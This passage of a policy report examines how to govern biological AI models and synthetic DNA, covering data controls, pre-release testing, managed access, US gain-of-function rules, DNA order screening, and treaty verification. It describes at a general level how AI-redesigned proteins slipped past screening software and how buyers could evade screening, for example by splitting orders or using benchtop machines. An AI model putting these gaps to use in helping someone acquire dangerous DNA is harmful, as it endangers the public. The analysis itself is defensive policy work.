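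The framework could fail in several ways. It covers only newly created data, so everything already public would stay public. It also assumes that models need laboratory measurements to become dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses function, and that the framework's levels would need revision if such models improve enough. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, calls it an open question whether controls could cover only human pathogens or would have to extend to broader biological data. Extending them much further would remove the proposal's main attraction, that most biologists would never notice it. Data cross borders easily, so one large country that published everything would undo the other countries' controls.

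### Testing before release

Developers or government evaluators can measure what a model can do before anyone else uses it. The right test depends on the danger. On a RAND podcast, Guerra distinguished between AI that helps a person acquire a biological weapon, AI that helps someone get around biosecurity controls, and AI that designs agents not found in nature. Trials with human participants, like the 2025 trial with novices, can measure the first danger. For a specialised design model, evaluators can compare its predictions with laboratory measurements, as Maiwald and colleagues did. Governments have some capacity for this work, including at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American standards agency, where Guerra helped build it.

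Confirming that an AI model can design a more transmissible virus would require making the virus, which is the kind of dangerous research governments want to stop. Evaluators therefore have to use safer substitutes, such as existing measurements or viruses that cannot infect people, and judge how far the results carry over. These tests may raise false alarms or miss dangerous models.

Regulators also have to decide which models to test. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold for biological models at 10²³ operations. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per parameter for each unit of training data), the largest model that Maiwald and colleagues trained took about 6 × 10²¹ operations to train. That is far below the US threshold and also below the 10²² operations at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would start requiring approval.

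A threshold based on training data or measured abilities would catch more of these models. It would also cover many university groups that have no staff for safety testing. Governments could reduce that burden by testing models free of charge and exempting those not trained on data about dangerous pathogens. But a pass would apply only to the version tested.

### Managed access and open weights

Developers of biological models usually publish the weights, the numbers a model has learned, so that anyone can download and run it. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose making only tools at the lowest of four risk levels fully open. Users of the others would have to show that they are legitimate, with stricter checks at higher levels. A developer could relax those checks if it kept the weights on its own server and let users send queries,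 because it could then watch for misuse and keep its safeguards in place. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development*, a 2026 shortlist of safeguards, includes filters on the requests users send to biological design tools and on the tools' outputs.

Some companies already do something similar, partly for commercial reasons. Google DeepMind lets anyone query AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, but allows only users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation to download the weights. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that attach to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs, but Owens reports that the company does not make protein design generally available in its most capable model.

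Scientists who can only send queries to a model cannot adapt it to their own problem or inspect it to see why it fails, and they may be unable to repeat a published result if the developer changes or closes the service. A drug company may not want to send secret designs to someone else's server. Hosting a model also costs money long after a research grant has ended, so Carter and Butchello ask funders to provide cheap or free computing for developers who manage access properly.

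The restrictions could increase or reduce fairness. A biologist at a little-known university may struggle to prove that her work is legitimate, but if she lacks the computers to run a large model, a hosted service would give her more than a download would. Carter and Butchello make equitable access one of their two main principles, and a treaty would need to include it for poorer countries to accept the restrictions.

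Managed access fails completely if someone leaks the weights or another developer publishes an equally capable model. It also depends on the developer to judge the risk of its own product, which is a good reason for governments to set the levels. Vetting is good at keeping out anonymous amateurs, but the scientists in Anthropic's September cases worked at real institutions, and some could probably have passed an affiliation check. Because trained groups are the greater concern, monitoring use after granting access may be more valuable than vetting.

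### The American pauses on gain-of-function research

Governments can also restrict laboratory work. Gain-of-function research, as the U.S. government (2014) defined it, "improves the ability of a pathogen to cause disease". Researchers do it to judge which natural viruses might start a pandemic and to prepare vaccines and treatments, but an accident or theft could cause the kind of pandemic they are trying to prevent. The United States suspended federal funding for some of this work in 2014 and again in 2025. These suspensions are the best precedent for a narrow ban on research.

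The funding pause of 17 October 2014 followed a series of safety failures at federal laboratories. In *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014), the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, told scientists that it would give no new money to certain projects while the government weighed their risks and benefits. The pause covered only projects that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals.

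*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out two careful features of the pause's design. The pause applied to every federal agency, although only the health department had funded the projects in question, so scientists could not turn to another agency for the money. Agency heads could exempt work only if it was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security.

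The pause cut off funding for 21 studies, according to Discover's *NIH to Resume Funding Controversial 'Gain-of-Function' Research*. Officials later let about ten of them resume. Agencies stopped the work quickly because the definition was short and one department paid for all of it. The pause did not apply to private money or to other countries' laboratories. Nobody has shown that it prevented an accident, and proving this would be very hard.

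NIH (2017) lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, after more than three years, once the health department had a framework for reviewing individual projects. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, reviewers considered experiments that enhanced a pathogen likely to be highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, but not natural pathogens, however dangerous. The framework stopped some research. *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a list from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), shows that the enhanced-pathogen parts of a project referred in 2019 received no funding, and neither did a project referred in 2024. But only a handful of projects reached the reviewers, so either very little research of this kind existed or the definition was narrow enough to exclude most of it.

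A broader policy written in 2024 was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Trump signed an order that suspended funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy. The White House missed the September deadline for the replacement. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a government contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

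The replacement, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), finally appeared on 20 July 2026. It no longer lists particular pathogens. Research counts as dangerous if it could have significant negative consequences for society and aims at, achieves or substantially risks any of seven outcomes. These include greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment, evasion of immunity and the revival of an extinct pathogen. Creating mirror organisms also counts, so a U.S. funding ban now backs the voluntary restraint that scientists proposed in 2024.

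Federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research. If a project only has the potential to become dangerous, an independent body must review it first, normally within 90 days. Officials can request a faster review for an emergency or for work critical to national security. Scientists must state in writing whether their project falls under the policy, and reviewers may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. An institution that violates the policy can lose its current funding and become ineligible for up to five years. The policy also bans federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern" or by listed institutions and individuals abroad.

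The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research largely exempts computer work. Scientists may develop biological AI models and use them to design new biological agents, unless a listed foreign entity takes part. The policy applies once someone proposes to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the government chose to have an interagency group monitor AI in biology instead of prohibiting funding for it. This avoids burdening honest modellers, but it means the main American rule on dangerous biology does not restrict the publication of a model, however capable.

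Officials say the policy does not prohibit developing vaccines and other essential medical products. The American Society for Microbiology warns that the restrictions could still hinder the response to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. Specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) share this concern. The severity of the harm will depend on how reviewers treat borderline projects, which is not yet known because the policy is so new.

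The earlier pause is easier to copy into a treaty, because a scientist in any country could tell whether a project involved one of three viruses. The 2026 definition will not go out of date when a new pathogen appears, but it requires people to judge whether an outcome has a "non-trivial likelihood". Bloomfield and colleagues criticise American research rules for similarly vague standards that committees apply differently. They also object that many of these rules apply only to scientists with government grants. The 2026 policy has the same limit, and its drafters acknowledge that Congress would have to pass a law to stop all privately funded work.

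Both episodes also show that a temporary halt can last longer than planned. The 2025 suspension remains in force until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the new review process. Until then, it delays useful projects as well as dangerous ones. Negotiators who want a moratorium should therefore agree on the review process first, or at least set a date on which the halt ends unless states renew it.

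### A vaccine-design model under these rules

Suppose an American university team uses federal money to train a model on the surface proteins of coronaviruses that infect people. The team adds its own laboratory measurements of how mutations weaken antibody binding, so that the model can predict which variants will escape immunity. The team wants to develop a vaccine that will still work next year. Carter and Butchello warn that someone could misuse such a model to design a more harmful variant.

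| Rule | Status | Effect on the project |
|---|---|---|
| BWC | In force | None, because the purpose is peaceful |
| US policy of July 2026, for building the model | In force | None, unless a listed foreign entity takes part |
| US policy of July 2026, for laboratory tests | In force, with agencies still carrying it out | Review or prohibition if the team plans to make live viruses that escape immunity; probably none for harmless protein fragments |
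| Exclusion of viral data | Voluntary | Would remove the data that the model needs |
| Biosecurity Data Levels | Proposal | Existing public data stay open; new sequences fall under level 1 and the new antibody measurements probably under level 4 |
| Testing before release | Voluntary | Would reveal that the model can predict immune escape |
| Managed access | Voluntary | Vetted vaccine developers could use the model, but the public could not download it |

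Under present rules, the team could build the model and publish its weights without anyone's permission. The first binding restriction would apply when someone proposed to make an altered virus, and that person might be a stranger in another country.

Compulsory data exclusion would be the wrong remedy here because it would eliminate the model's value along with its danger. A treaty that required exclusion would need to provide a licence for vaccine research. A test score could determine how the team may release the model, but testing alone cannot settle the matter, because a high score would mean both that the model works and that it could be misused.

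Managed access suits this case best. Fairly few laboratories design coronavirus vaccines, so vetting them would be practical, and most of the benefit would remain. The data levels would support this approach, because Bloomfield and colleagues would bar scientists who trained a model on highly hazardous data from taking its weights out of the secure system. However, a rival team could build a weaker version from sequences that are already public.

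If a partner at a listed foreign institution joined the project in this example, federal funding would become unlawful even for the computer work, however harmless the model. If a private company with no federal funding did all the work itself, the policy would only encourage it to follow equivalent procedures, even when it made live viruses. The company could later lose eligibility for federal grants and contracts, but that may not worry a company that never planned to apply.

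## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A genome designed on a computer cannot infect anyone until somebody turns it into DNA. Most laboratories order the DNA online from a company, which makes it and ships it within days. Many biosecurity specialists would put the main controls at this step, because a DNA company has premises, records and a customer with a delivery address, whereas strangers can copy a model's weights without leaving a trace. Screening also works the same way whether the customer got the design from an AI model or from a journal article.

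The idea of screening DNA orders predates modern AI. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that in 2006 an American government advisory board recommended concentrating on the point where customers order synthetic DNA. By then, scientists had rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus from synthetic DNA. Also in 2006, somebody bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not properly vetted the buyer. AI makes screening more urgent because, if it reduces the expertise attackers need, access to materials becomes a more important obstacle.

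### From order to shipment

When an order arrives, the company's software compares it with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If the software finds a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use. The company can then ship the order, ask for more information, refuse, or refer the matter to the authorities. *Closing the implementation gap* (Peresson and Stadler, 2026) calls for the EU to standardise these choices, partly because companies that fear liability may otherwise block harmless orders.

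Vaccine developers have good reasons to order such sequences, so a match is not evidence of wrongdoing. The decision to fill an order therefore depends heavily on the customer check, which ChinaTalk describes as the hardest part of screening. Under British guidance, providers should verify the customer's identity for every order, not only flagged ones, and have customers update their details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. Depending on the organism, customers may also have to prove that they are legally allowed to hold the sequence.

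Gammack, who heads a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is expensive to run, delays some orders and occasionally means turning business away. A company that screens may lose orders to a competitor that doesn't.

### Sequences that no list contains

Comparing an order with a list works when the threat resembles something already known. Gammack warns that this method becomes less reliable when AI can redesign a sequence while preserving its dangerous function.

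In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, a team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft used AI tools to redesign proteins known to be dangerous, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through several companies' screening software. The software missed some of the redesigned versions. The team alerted the suppliers before publishing, and most of them updated their programs. The updated programs caught nearly all the designs that seemed most likely to work.

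The test was done entirely on computers and nobody made the proteins, so the study does not show how many of the missed designs would have been harmful. The repair was fairly quick, which is encouraging, but it dealt with the design tools of that time, and newer ones will need new tests. Mehta and Hopkins warn that policies built around fixed lists may soon be obsolete. A law should therefore require regular testing of the software against AI-designed sequences and leave the list to regulators, who can change it quickly.

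### Why nearly every provider has to take part

Much of the industry already screens orders voluntarily. Several companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to agree on common safeguards, and ChinaTalk reports that firms with roughly 80% of the world's synthesis capacity now screen. The remaining 20% or so is a larger gap than it may seem.

If 90% of providers screen their orders and a buyer tries ten at random, the probability that all ten screen is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. The buyer therefore has about a 65% chance of reaching at least one provider that does not screen. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of coverage.

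| Share of providers that screen | Chance that ten random providers include at least one that does not |
|---|---|
| 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 65% |
| 95% | 40% |
| 99% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

About 99.5% of providers would have to screen for the chance to fall below 5%. The 80% figure for capacity can't be used directly in this table, because a few large firms hold much of the capacity and the share of providers that screen may be lower.

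The calculation assumes that a refusal has no consequences for the buyer. In practice, a company might report the attempt, and with 90% coverage, a random first order has a 90% chance of going to a company that screens. A duty to report suspicious orders would therefore make repeated attempts risky for the buyer. But a buyer who knows which company doesn't screen needs only one attempt.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set 2030 targets that take this into account. They want more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and they want policies and disclosures to leave a bad actor unsure which companies might let an order through. Without that uncertainty, 80% would be far too low. But the uncertainty is hard to preserve under a voluntary system, because honest customers also want to know which suppliers are responsible.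 Peresson and Stadler suggest a public EU registry of compliant providers, which would make unlisted companies easy to identify. A registry is much safer when the law bars those companies from selling.

### American policy and the bills in Congress

The United States has so far regulated buyers who receive federal money. A framework published in April 2024 required them to use only suppliers that screened orders. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, suppliers were at first to screen sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), and from October 2026 those of at least 50. The first stage was due to begin on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

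The replacement came 15 months late, on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes it as stronger than the old framework in several ways. Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and check every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will send test orders to see whether the checks work. An institution risks the same loss of funding as under the July research policy, even if only one of its researchers breaks the rules. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

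The policy does not cover private laboratories or individuals who take no federal money. *A risk-based framework* cites an estimate that research without federal funding makes up 25% of American work on human pathogens. Suppliers with both federally funded and other customers may screen everyone, but those with no federally funded customers have little reason to. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, doubts that NIST will get the funds for its new duties, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report.

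Congress could close the gap by regulating sellers instead. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in January. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write rules for every company, American or foreign, that sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States. Auditors would test companies at random intervals, and penalties could reach $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organisation. Universities with a good record could get faster review, and the rules could exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks. The bill's definition of a covered company seems to omit American companies that sell only to foreign customers, which would be a gap in a law meant to prevent a pandemic.

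A House bill, H.R. 10197, has been in committee since it was introduced on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge it with the Senate bill and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 3029* (2026), a more modest bill on technical standards, appears to have reached the Senate in July. BillTrack50 reports that it would authorise $5 million a year for NIST's work through 2031. The bill would help with testing but wouldn't require anyone to screen orders.

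People who agree on little else support a mandatory rule. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed an open letter published on 3 June 2026, which appears in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Other signatories include many life scientists, the heads of several DNA companies and Sayash Kapoor, a prominent sceptic of claims about AI. They asked Congress to make screening compulsory for DNA providers and makers of synthesis machines, and to have providers keep records of all orders so that investigators can trace a threat that screening missed. The signatories call the evidence on AI's present contribution to biological risk "genuinely mixed" and argue that the case for screening does not depend on it.

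Many of the signatories would gain from such a law, or at least lose little. AI companies would bear almost none of the cost, and large DNA companies that already screen would no longer be undercut by rivals that don't. These interests do not make the signatories wrong about the gap in the law. Mehta and Hopkins see a risk that regulation will entrench the largest firms, which free software and public testing standards would reduce.

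### Rules elsewhere

*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* points out that no binding global standard requires all providers to make the same checks. The International Organization for Standardization published a technical standard for screening, ISO 20688-2, in 2024, but countries do not have to follow it.

| Place | Main measure | Status | Who would have to screen |
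|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of November 2026 | Phased in until October 2027 | Suppliers to recipients of federal life sciences funding |
| United States | Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | Senate bill | All companies that sell to customers in the country |
| European Union | Biotech Act | Proposed in December 2025 | All companies that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU |
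| United Kingdom | Screening guidance | Published in October 2024 | Nobody; compliance is voluntary |
| China | No dedicated national rule | Some large companies volunteer | Nobody |

The EU proposal would have the strongest penalties, up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expected its adoption in 2027. Peresson and Stadler cite a RAND Europe estimate that mandatory EU rules would bring €4.6 billion a year in benefits, or about €6 in avoided losses for each euro spent, while voluntary measures would bring only €193 million. The comparison is more useful than the totals, which depend on the very uncertain likelihood of a man-made epidemic.

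### The case for a US–China agreement

According to ChinaTalk, about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China. If every provider elsewhere screened and none in China did, there would be about a 98% chance that ten providers chosen at random would include at least one that did not screen. The actual situation is better, because BGI, GenScript and Tsingke Biotech, all large Chinese companies, belong to the international consortium. But their smaller competitors have no legal duty to follow them.

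An agreement on screening would be narrow and would place little burden on AI developers. Test orders would be a relatively easy way to verify compliance, at least by commercial suppliers. ChinaTalk argues that biotechnology companies need not lose much either, because ordering DNA takes days while developing a drug takes years.

ChinaTalk also distinguishes screening from ordinary arms control, in which a country that keeps its promise can end up weaker than a rival that cheats. A country that screens its own suppliers reduces its own risk of an epidemic whatever its rival does. China has additional reasons to want screening. Its leading AI models have weaker safeguards against biological misuse than Western ones, and users can download many of them, so a check on DNA orders matters more. The government already verifies the identity of most of its population, which could also make customer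 checks easier.

If this argument is right, each country should act without waiting for the other, yet neither has made screening compulsory across its market. The obstacles seem to be mostly domestic, such as limited budgets and a slow Congress. An agreement would be useful mainly for setting a deadline and a common test.

Mehta and Hopkins propose an alternative that needs no diplomacy, a rule for everyone who sells synthetic DNA to American customers. Those customers make 30–40% of the world's purchases, so the rule could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. That would be a large gain, but half is not enough, given the arithmetic above, and a Chinese company that sells only at home would have no reason to change.

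Mistrust would be a bigger problem if an agreement required the two governments to share information about suspicious customers. Such sharing helps catch a buyer who tries one country after another, but it could also expose company secrets or be used for intelligence work. Negotiators could start by having each country make screening mandatory, accept the same technical tests, and keep customer records within its borders. They could later add a requirement that the countries warn each other about refused orders.

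### What screening would still miss

Benchtop synthesisers make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, so no outside company has to see the order. The November policy requires new machines bought with federal money to run only jobs that a verified screening program has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many machines already in laboratories. Manufacturers may offer to replace or buy back these machines, but the policy doesn't oblige them to. Peresson and Stadler suggest updating the software on older machines where possible, or having the institution check each job before it reaches the machine. ChinaTalk considers today's machines too limited to be "magic pathogen printers". Governments therefore still have time to build controls into new machines before more capable ones become common.

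A buyer may divide a dangerous sequence among several orders or suppliers. Each company could then follow all its rules without seeing anything alarming, so better software at one company cannot solve the problem. The Senate bill would create a shared system for companies to submit information about suspect orders without revealing their customers' secrets. Complete records would also help investigators afterwards, though the material might already be in use by then.

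A trained scientist at a real institution may also pass every check, as with managed access to models. Gronvall notes that biologists can alter existing DNA in many ways without having it synthesised from scratch. She calls screening one measure among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Coller, who supports the Senate bill, adds that a preventive system would have to fail only once for harm to occur.

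Screening cannot stop states that have their own laboratories. A government weapons programme can make its DNA instead of ordering it, and the officials who enforce the screening rules work for the same government. A US–China agreement on screening could make it harder for a terrorist to buy dangerous DNA in either country, but it would reveal almost nothing about the work of either government's military laboratories.

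## Checking that states comply

A government that gives up a weapon wants to know whether its rivals have given it up too. Fear of secret cheating can't be the only reason agreements fail, because a government could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments seldom do so because inspectors looking for a banned weapon also see other things, such as how well a base is defended, which a rival could use in a war.

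Any agreement has to meet two requirements, which Coe and Vaynman call transparency and security. Monitoring must make cheating likely enough to be detected, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring side would do better to break the agreement and exploit what it has learned. For some weapons, no level of access meets both requirements.

### Why inspections are hard to agree on

After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive international inspections. In Coe and Vaynman's account, it did so because Saddam Hussein's government believed that the United States would use the inspectors' findings to help overthrow it, not because it was hiding weapons. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the 2003 war.

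Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they might reveal its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general limits without them. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

Inspections need to detect violations without exposing too many other secrets, and how hard this is depends on the technology. If a banned item looks like a permitted one, inspectors need closer access. If armies and civilian industry use the technology everywhere, close access exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement. Battleships are easy to tell from cargo ships, so observing them from a distance was enough. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors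 need to go inside, but such plants are few and isolated, and many governments allow it.

Harmless and dangerous uses of drones and biotechnology are hard to tell apart, and inspections can expose secrets. Anti-satellite weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union repeatedly failed to ban between 1978 and 1989, had the same two problems. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and close inspection would have exposed valuable military and commercial technology.

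The table applies the two tests to the bans and rules discussed so far. Synthesis screening does best on both.

| Ban or rule | Would monitoring reveal a breach? | What else would monitoring expose? |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomous weapons without human control | Rarely, because control depends on software and procedure | Sensors, tactics and resistance to jamming |
| No autonomous weapons that target people | Sometimes, if inspectors can test what a weapon recognises | Sensors, and the objects the weapon fails to recognise |
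| No AI in the decision to launch nuclear weapons | Hardly ever | A state's most closely guarded command systems |
| No use of AI to make biological weapons | Rarely, because the work resembles medical research | Defensive research and company secrets |
| Limits on dangerous biological AI models | Yes for published models, no for secret ones | Little for published models; weights and data for private ones |
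| Compulsory synthesis screening | Yes for commercial suppliers, through test orders | Very little |
| No creation of mirror life | Yes, if inspectors reach the right laboratory | Fairly little, because few laboratories could attempt it |

### When autonomy is a software setting

Suppose inspectors visit a depot of a thousand attack drones. Each has a camera, a processor and a warhead, which it would need even if a pilot chose every target. A change of software can make such a drone autonomous, so the army can show the inspectors one version of the software and load another after they leave.

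Letting inspectors read the drone's program could expose it to rivals, who could learn how the drone copes with jamming and how to disguise a tank from it. Even after reading the program, inspectors might not know how the drone would behave, because its recognition system consists largely of numbers learned from training images. They would have to test it on many scenes, and the army could still use a different version in combat.

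Negotiators could reveal less by limiting features that outsiders can observe, such as the number of launchers, the size of the warhead or the areas where an army deploys its drones. These limits would reduce the damage that autonomous weapons could do, but they wouldn't establish whether a person or the weapon chose a target. A ban on attack drones without a communications link wouldn't establish this either. A drone with a working radio can still choose its own target, and many ordinary guided missiles have no link after launch, so a missing link doesn't show that a weapon is autonomous.

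Another approach would follow the SALT II treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979. Because satellites could not see how many warheads were inside a missile, the two governments agreed that once either had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type would count as carrying them. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise count every drone of a type as autonomous once one of them had selected its own target in a test. This would fit the capability-based definition that diplomats adopted in September 2026. But a rival can watch a long-range missile test from a distance, and drone tests would be harder to detect because engineers can test the software indoors or on a computer.

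Test records could help investigators check compliance, although an army won't want to publish how often its weapons fail. It could instead publish a cryptographic hash of each record and software version. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. It changes if the file changes, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. After a disputed attack, the army could give the original file in confidence to investigators, who could confirm that it hadn't been altered since the hash was published. This would not prove that the test was honest or that the weapon used in the attack was running the recorded software version.

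Attack logs would give more direct evidence of whether a human controlled an attack. A control station could record what the operator saw, when the operator approved the target and when the radio link failed. If the link failed at 10:04 and the drone hit a different vehicle at 10:19, the log would be strong evidence that the drone had selected that vehicle itself. Logs would also show if an officer approved strikes after only a few seconds' review. However, the accused army keeps the logs. A treaty could make failing to preserve them a breach in itself, so that an army could not escape blame by deleting them. But the army could still falsify a log or claim that enemy fire had destroyed the station.

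Investigators can also use survivors' accounts, radio recordings and captured drones. By examining an undamaged drone, they may be able to show that it could choose targets, even if they can't prove that it did so in a particular attack. The September elements mostly restrict use, so proof of the capability alone would not establish a breach. If states restored the deleted ban on making and stockpiling unlawful weapons, one captured drone could be important evidence.

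These methods are better at exposing mass use of autonomous weapons than at enforcing a rule on every strike. Investigators may never learn whether a person chose a single drone's target. But if several hundred drones attacked separate people within minutes, under heavy jamming, the attacking army would have to explain where its operators were and how they had kept contact with the drones.

### Why chemical inspections are easier

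Unlike the BWC, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has an inspectorate. Its parties declare any weapons they hold and the industrial plants that handle certain chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects the plants and verifies the destruction of the weapons. In July 2023 the United States finished destroying what was then the world's last declared stockpile. A party can also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, though none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

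Under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), governments mainly exchange voluntary annual reports. Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, attributes the lack of an inspectorate to governments' fear that inspectors would expose pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies' secrets. This can't be the full explanation, because chemical companies have secrets too and the Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspectors.

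Biological weapons programmes are also harder to inspect than chemical ones. Using nerve agent on a large scale takes tonnes of it, made from particular ingredients that inspectors can trace. But a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample, so inspectors learn very little from measuring what is in its freezer. The same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, in the Georgetown Security Studies Review, adds that staff can clean a biological site quickly before inspectors arrive.

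Even the chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, can't guarantee compliance. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, but OPCW investigators later found that its air force had used sarin in 2017. Inspectors had not prevented the attacks, though their findings gave other governments a basis for acting against Syria that didn't depend on a rival's accusation.

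### The Soviet programme and the failed protocol

The Soviet Union committed the worst known violation of the BWC. It signed the treaty in 1972 and was one of the three governments that kept the official text, but it almost immediately expanded its biological weapons programme. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed medicines and vaccines.

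In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the laboratory but could not prove it. Foreign scientists did not study the outbreak on site until the 1990s, when they found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

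Western governments learned much more about the programme in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. In an essay that Dnes.bg reprinted as *Изкуственият интелект променя биологичните оръжия*, a former Pentagon official recalls leading American work to eliminate stocks of lethal pathogens in Russia and other former Soviet republics.

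Russia, Britain and the United States also agreed in 1992 to visit one another's biological sites. The visits ended within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories. Russian teams visited plants owned by the American drug company Pfizer, which did not reduce the industry's opposition to inspections.

Without inspections, the Soviet Union was able to hide a large biological weapons programme. Inspectors might still have missed it, because Biopreparat could have pointed to its civilian purpose. But they could have asked why a maker of medicines needed so much production capacity and so many military staff, and a refusal to let them in would have been informative.

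From 1995 to 2001, diplomats negotiated a protocol to give the BWC this kind of monitoring. States would have declared their most relevant facilities, a new organisation would have visited some of them, and any party could have requested an investigation of a suspected breach. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat but would expose defensive research and commercial secrets, which would mean the draft failed both of Coe and Vaynman's tests.

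Supporters thought that declarations and visits would make a hidden programme more expensive to run and give honest governments a way to answer suspicions, though they had never expected the protocol to provide certainty. This was a reasonable case for trying it, but the American security concern was also real. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a small germ-production plant from commercially available parts and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials called the projects defensive. Foreign inspectors would have had to take their word for it or see work that the United States wanted to keep secret.

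### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC. He promised "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Kremlin quickly endorsed the idea, according to Responsible Statecraft. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged governments to use the political opening instead of analysing the details.

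The United States gave few details of the initiative. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* notes that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on it, and that his government published no plan. On 15 December Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, presented the initiative at a lunchtime event in Geneva. He suggested that AI could help governments complete their annual reports, flag worrying research, trace the source of an incident and improve synthesis screening. He mentioned verification in his last paragraph but did not connect it with AI. The United States submitted no working paper on the idea to that month's talks.

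The same day, Russian objections reduced the annual meeting of BWC parties in Geneva to procedural business, as CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) reports. Russia had praised the proposal but was no more cooperative at the meeting. In August 2026 American delegates raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in a draft on verification. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports on those talks, records no American proposal for an AI system. For now the initiative is a list of possible uses for AI, and states have not agreed on a system.

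One sensible use of AI would be to compare a government's annual reports with its budgets, purchases, patents and scientific publications. The comparison might show that a laboratory had suddenly stopped publishing, or had begun to buy equipment for handling very infectious organisms. An analyst could then review the finding, and another government could ask for an explanation. The Georgetown article proposes a voluntary one-year trial along these lines, which would not require any country to admit foreign inspectors.

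Of the 113 governments that submitted annual reports in 2025, 74 (65%) restricted access to theirs. A system that used only public reports would examine the most open countries and reveal little about the rest. It might even discourage openness, because governments that published more would face more questions.

### What a good detector would find

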